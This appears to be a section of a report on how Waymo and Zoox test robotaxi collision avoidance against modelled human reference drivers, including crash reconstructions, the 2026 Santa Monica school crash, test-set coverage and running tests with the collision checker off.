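Waymo has also used its reference driver to study real crashes. Scanlon and colleagues looked at all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers then simulated Waymo's system in place of one of the original drivers.

The study did not substitute Waymo's car for pedestrians, motorcyclists or heavy vehicles, and it left out roads that had changed since the crash or had speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes, which yielded 91 cases because Waymo's car could replace either driver in some of them. In 52 cases the replaced driver had started the conflict, and Waymo's car did not repeat any of those mistakes. In the other 39, someone else had started it.

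Of those 39 cases, the researchers excluded three in which another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In 20 others, the car avoided the conflict without urgent action, for example by slowing early. The researchers compared the car with the reference driver in the remaining 16.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |
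| Share of that risk remaining | 7% | 16% |

The difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The injury results are stronger evidence, because Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts in which at least one of the two drivers crashed. If the drivers were equally good, the chance of that would be only 1 in 64.

But in all six, another road user was turning left across the car's path. Both drivers avoided every collision in the seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles. The study therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's system is better than an attentive human at avoiding pedestrians.

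The reference driver took over from Waymo's car and benefited from that car's lawful speed and early slowing, so the 84% also doesn't measure what an attentive human would have achieved in the original driver's seat. In one case, however, Waymo's car was driving at the speed limit and the original driver slightly below it. The reference driver therefore started faster than the original driver, and its simulated crash carried a higher injury risk than the real one.

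All four researchers worked for Waymo, which also built the simulator and the reference driver. They did not test failures of individual software components, and the reconstructions mostly leave out surrounding traffic that a swerving car might hit. Scanlon and colleagues republished the study with the same figures in 2026 through SAE, the engineering society, so the results appear to describe software from about 2022.

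### Zoox's rare avoidance scenarios

Zoox's test set has a narrower purpose. According to the framework reprinted by CleanTechnica, it covers conflicts that are too rare to affect the company's estimate of miles per injury and hard to find in driving logs. Many involve pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Matching or beating the "nominal" human driver on these conflicts is part of Zoox's process for clearing a release.

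This rule can catch failures that the estimate misses. In the earlier example, a software release that always injured a child who fell off a scooter raised the expected number of injuries by only 0.9%. Suppose the test set has a group of 100 variations of that fall, and the reference driver hits the child in 30 of them. The old software hits the child in 10 and passes. The new software hits the child in all 100 and fails, no matter how rare such falls are on the road.

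That holds only if Zoox scores such conflicts as a separate group, and Zoox doesn't state in its framework whether it does. The table compares what the two companies have published.

| | Waymo (2022) | Zoox (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 13,000 conflicts for San Francisco and Phoenix | Undisclosed |
| Selection | Combinations of road users and manoeuvres, crash records, driving logs | Rare conflicts, especially with pedestrians and cyclists; method undisclosed |
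| Reference driver | Always attentive | "Nominal", with no definition |
| Scoring | Collisions and serious-injury events | Undisclosed |
| Pass rule | At least equal in each of 35 groups and two totals | At least equal, but how Zoox combines the results is undisclosed |
| Results | Passed; group scores undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The Next Web describes Zoox's requirement as matching a "competent human", which is more specific than Zoox's own wording.

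How Zoox finds these conflicts is also unclear. Its senior director of system design, Qi Hommes, told The Robot Report that when a test vehicle encounters something unexpected, the team recreates it in simulation and generates many variations. But this set is for conflicts that rarely appear in driving logs, so Zoox must find at least some of them another way, perhaps from crash records or engineers' judgement.

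### A child outside a school

Waymo's reference driver is given the same speed as the car, so the score doesn't measure whether a careful human would have slowed down earlier. This became the main point of dispute after a crash in January 2026.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a crash in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school turned into the next street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

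Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo presents the difference as evidence of its system's safety benefit.

Koopman objects that this comparison measures only the reaction after the child appeared. He argues that a child running out from between vehicles during school drop-off is foreseeable, so a careful driver would already have slowed down. He accepts that models like Waymo's are useful but argues that they do not cover a driver's failure to respond to a risky setting. NHTSA raised a similar question in its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. The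 notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

By a rough calculation, the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have stopped it in the same distance if it had started at 15.9 miles per hour. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces the square by 17² − 6², or 253, and √253 is about 15.9. The table applies this calculation to other speeds, assuming that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car each time.

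| Driver | Starting speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, as reported | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, from Waymo's model | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, calculated | 15 mph | No impact |
| Attentive human, calculated | 13 mph | No impact |
| Waymo's car, calculated | 25 mph | At least 19 mph |

The calculation assumes that the human takes at least half a second to respond and brakes at 8.3 metres per second squared, the maximum in the 2022 version of Waymo's model. An attentive human who had slowed to 13 miles per hour would have avoided the girl, even if they reacted more slowly than the robotaxi.

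However, the car was already driving 17 miles per hour, 8 below the limit, and at the limit it would have hit her much harder. Many human drivers might have been going faster. To judge whether the car was careful enough, investigators would need data on how fast careful drivers go on that street during drop-off, which a model of reactions can't provide.

The crash would also count as a tie under the collision part of Waymo's own pass rule, because the car and the modelled human both hit the child, even though hitting a child at a lower speed is clearly better. The serious-injury part might separate them, depending on the estimated risk at each speed. Nuro's scale puts all pedestrian impacts between 5 and 15 miles per hour at the same severity level, so an impact at just under 6 would probably rank with one at 14.

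Waymo's announcement doesn't give the response time or distances behind the 14 mph figure. NHTSA asked the company for all its simulations and analyses of the crash, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's preliminary account from March 2026 doesn't give a probable cause. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo vehicle making contact with a child.

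Waymo has had wider problems with caution around schools. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator is questioning whether the company's 2025 recall worked. A car that passes a stopped bus may not be in a conflict, so a collision-avoidance test would not catch the mistake.

Koopman makes the same criticism of Zoox. On 17 January 2026 one of its robotaxis hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, and slowed down or moved over in the lane.

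The reference driver starts from the car's own behaviour, so a software update can also change the standard the car is scored against. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, whereas the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, but it was only one collision worse compared with the reference driver, because the car's new behaviour also changed when the reference driver began to respond. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it. The same effect could hide a change for the worse, such as a faster approach that caused extra collisions for both the car and the reference driver.

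Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't assess how well the car stays out of conflicts, and they suggest adding a second reference model to assess this. That model would have to represent how fast a careful person drives past a queue of cars outside a school.

### What a fixed set can miss

To check the coverage of its San Francisco and Phoenix set, Waymo compared it with 419 simulated collisions from test driving. In each case, a safety driver had taken over, and the simulator showed that the car would have collided if it had continued on its own. For 106 of the collisions (25%), the set contained nothing similar. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

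Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most conflicts, and Waymo added the missing ones. But these 106 conflicts were common enough to come up in test driving. The set probably lacks a larger share of the conflicts that are too rare to come up in testing, which Zoox's set is meant to cover.

A developer can look for conflicts missing from the test set by using software to search for situations in which the car fails. Waymo does this in other tests, but keeps this set fixed so it can compare successive releases on the same conflicts.

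Engineers can also end up tuning the software to a fixed set of conflicts. Waymo's engineers test individual software changes on theirs, and Scanlon and colleagues write that the company runs such tests daily. Suppose a car collides in 50 of 1,000 conflicts, and the engineers fix 40 of these failures with changes that help only in those scenes. The collision rate falls from 5% to 1% on the set but stays at 5% in new conflicts. A developer can guard against this by hiding some conflicts from its engineers and using them only to decide whether to release the software. Waymo regularly adds conflicts, which helps, but Kusano and colleagues don't mention keeping any hidden.

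The simulated sensors are another possible weakness. Most of Waymo's conflicts use real sensor recordings, which preserve noise that a simple simulator would leave out. Before starting a new driverless service, the company repeats about 70 conflicts on a track with soft mannequins. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and it is set to assume that every part of the car's software runs slowly. Both choices make the test harder for the car. However, the track tests cover only pedestrians and cyclists, because crashing into another vehicle would be too dangerous. Waymo also reran the whole set of conflicts with simulated light fog, but it tests sensor failures separately.

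Waymo's selection of conflicts may also leave out many in which a collision checker would help most, because the engineers concentrate on conflicts that an attentive human sometimes fails to avoid. One of the main reasons to have a checker is that a planner may miss a pedestrian in plain view, whom a human would easily avoid. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would have had two to four seconds to respond, so a reference driver would probably have avoided the pedestrian easily. Waymo relies on other tests to find failures in situations that are easy for people.

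### Running the set with the checker off

A pass shows that the whole vehicle did well enough, but not whether the collision checker contributed, because the primary planner might have passed without it. The developer could find out by running every conflict twice, with and without the checker.

Suppose a developer does this with 1,000 conflicts, in which the reference driver collides 85 times.

| | Checker on: collision | Checker on: no collision |
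|---|---|---|
| **Checker off: collision** | 45 | 35 |
| **Checker off: no collision** | 5 | 915 |

The car collides 80 times without the checker and 50 times with it, so it passes either way. The checker prevents 35 of the planner's 80 collisions (44%) and causes five new ones. The other 45 still happen, either because the checker misses an avoidable collision or because nothing could prevent it. The developer should also compare impact speeds, because the checker may have made some of these collisions less severe.

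The developer would have to repeat the runs. A variation of 1.5% of the conflicts, as in Waymo's groups, would be 15 collisions, half the difference between the two totals. The simulator would also need to supply raw sensor data to both perception systems, because neither could miss anything if it were given a finished list of objects. Even realistic data would make the checker look more independent than it is if the data left out smoke, dirt or other conditions that affect both systems at once.

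This comparison would still provide little evidence about false interventions, because every conflict in the set is an emergency. Waymo's scoring would also omit some of the harm from unnecessary braking, because its collision count excludes impacts that involve only the rear of the car, and neither of its two measures covers later collisions with road users outside the original conflict. The developer would need to make the same comparison on ordinary driving and count the unnecessary stops.

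Terrosi and colleagues and *AutoAgent0* compared results with and without a checker, but on research systems in simulators. Zoox's framework gives no such comparison for its own checker. Scanlon and colleagues write that the Waymo system's collision avoidance "cannot be disabled", so to estimate the benefit of the car's ordinary driving alone, they had to assume that every conflict requiring urgent action ended as badly as the original crash.

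That statement refers to all of the car's emergency braking and steering, not specifically to the validation layer Waymo described in 2026. Zoox's checker is a separate layer, so it should be easier to switch off in simulation. Since Zoox already simulates rare conflicts when it clears a release, a second run without the checker would mainly require more computing time.
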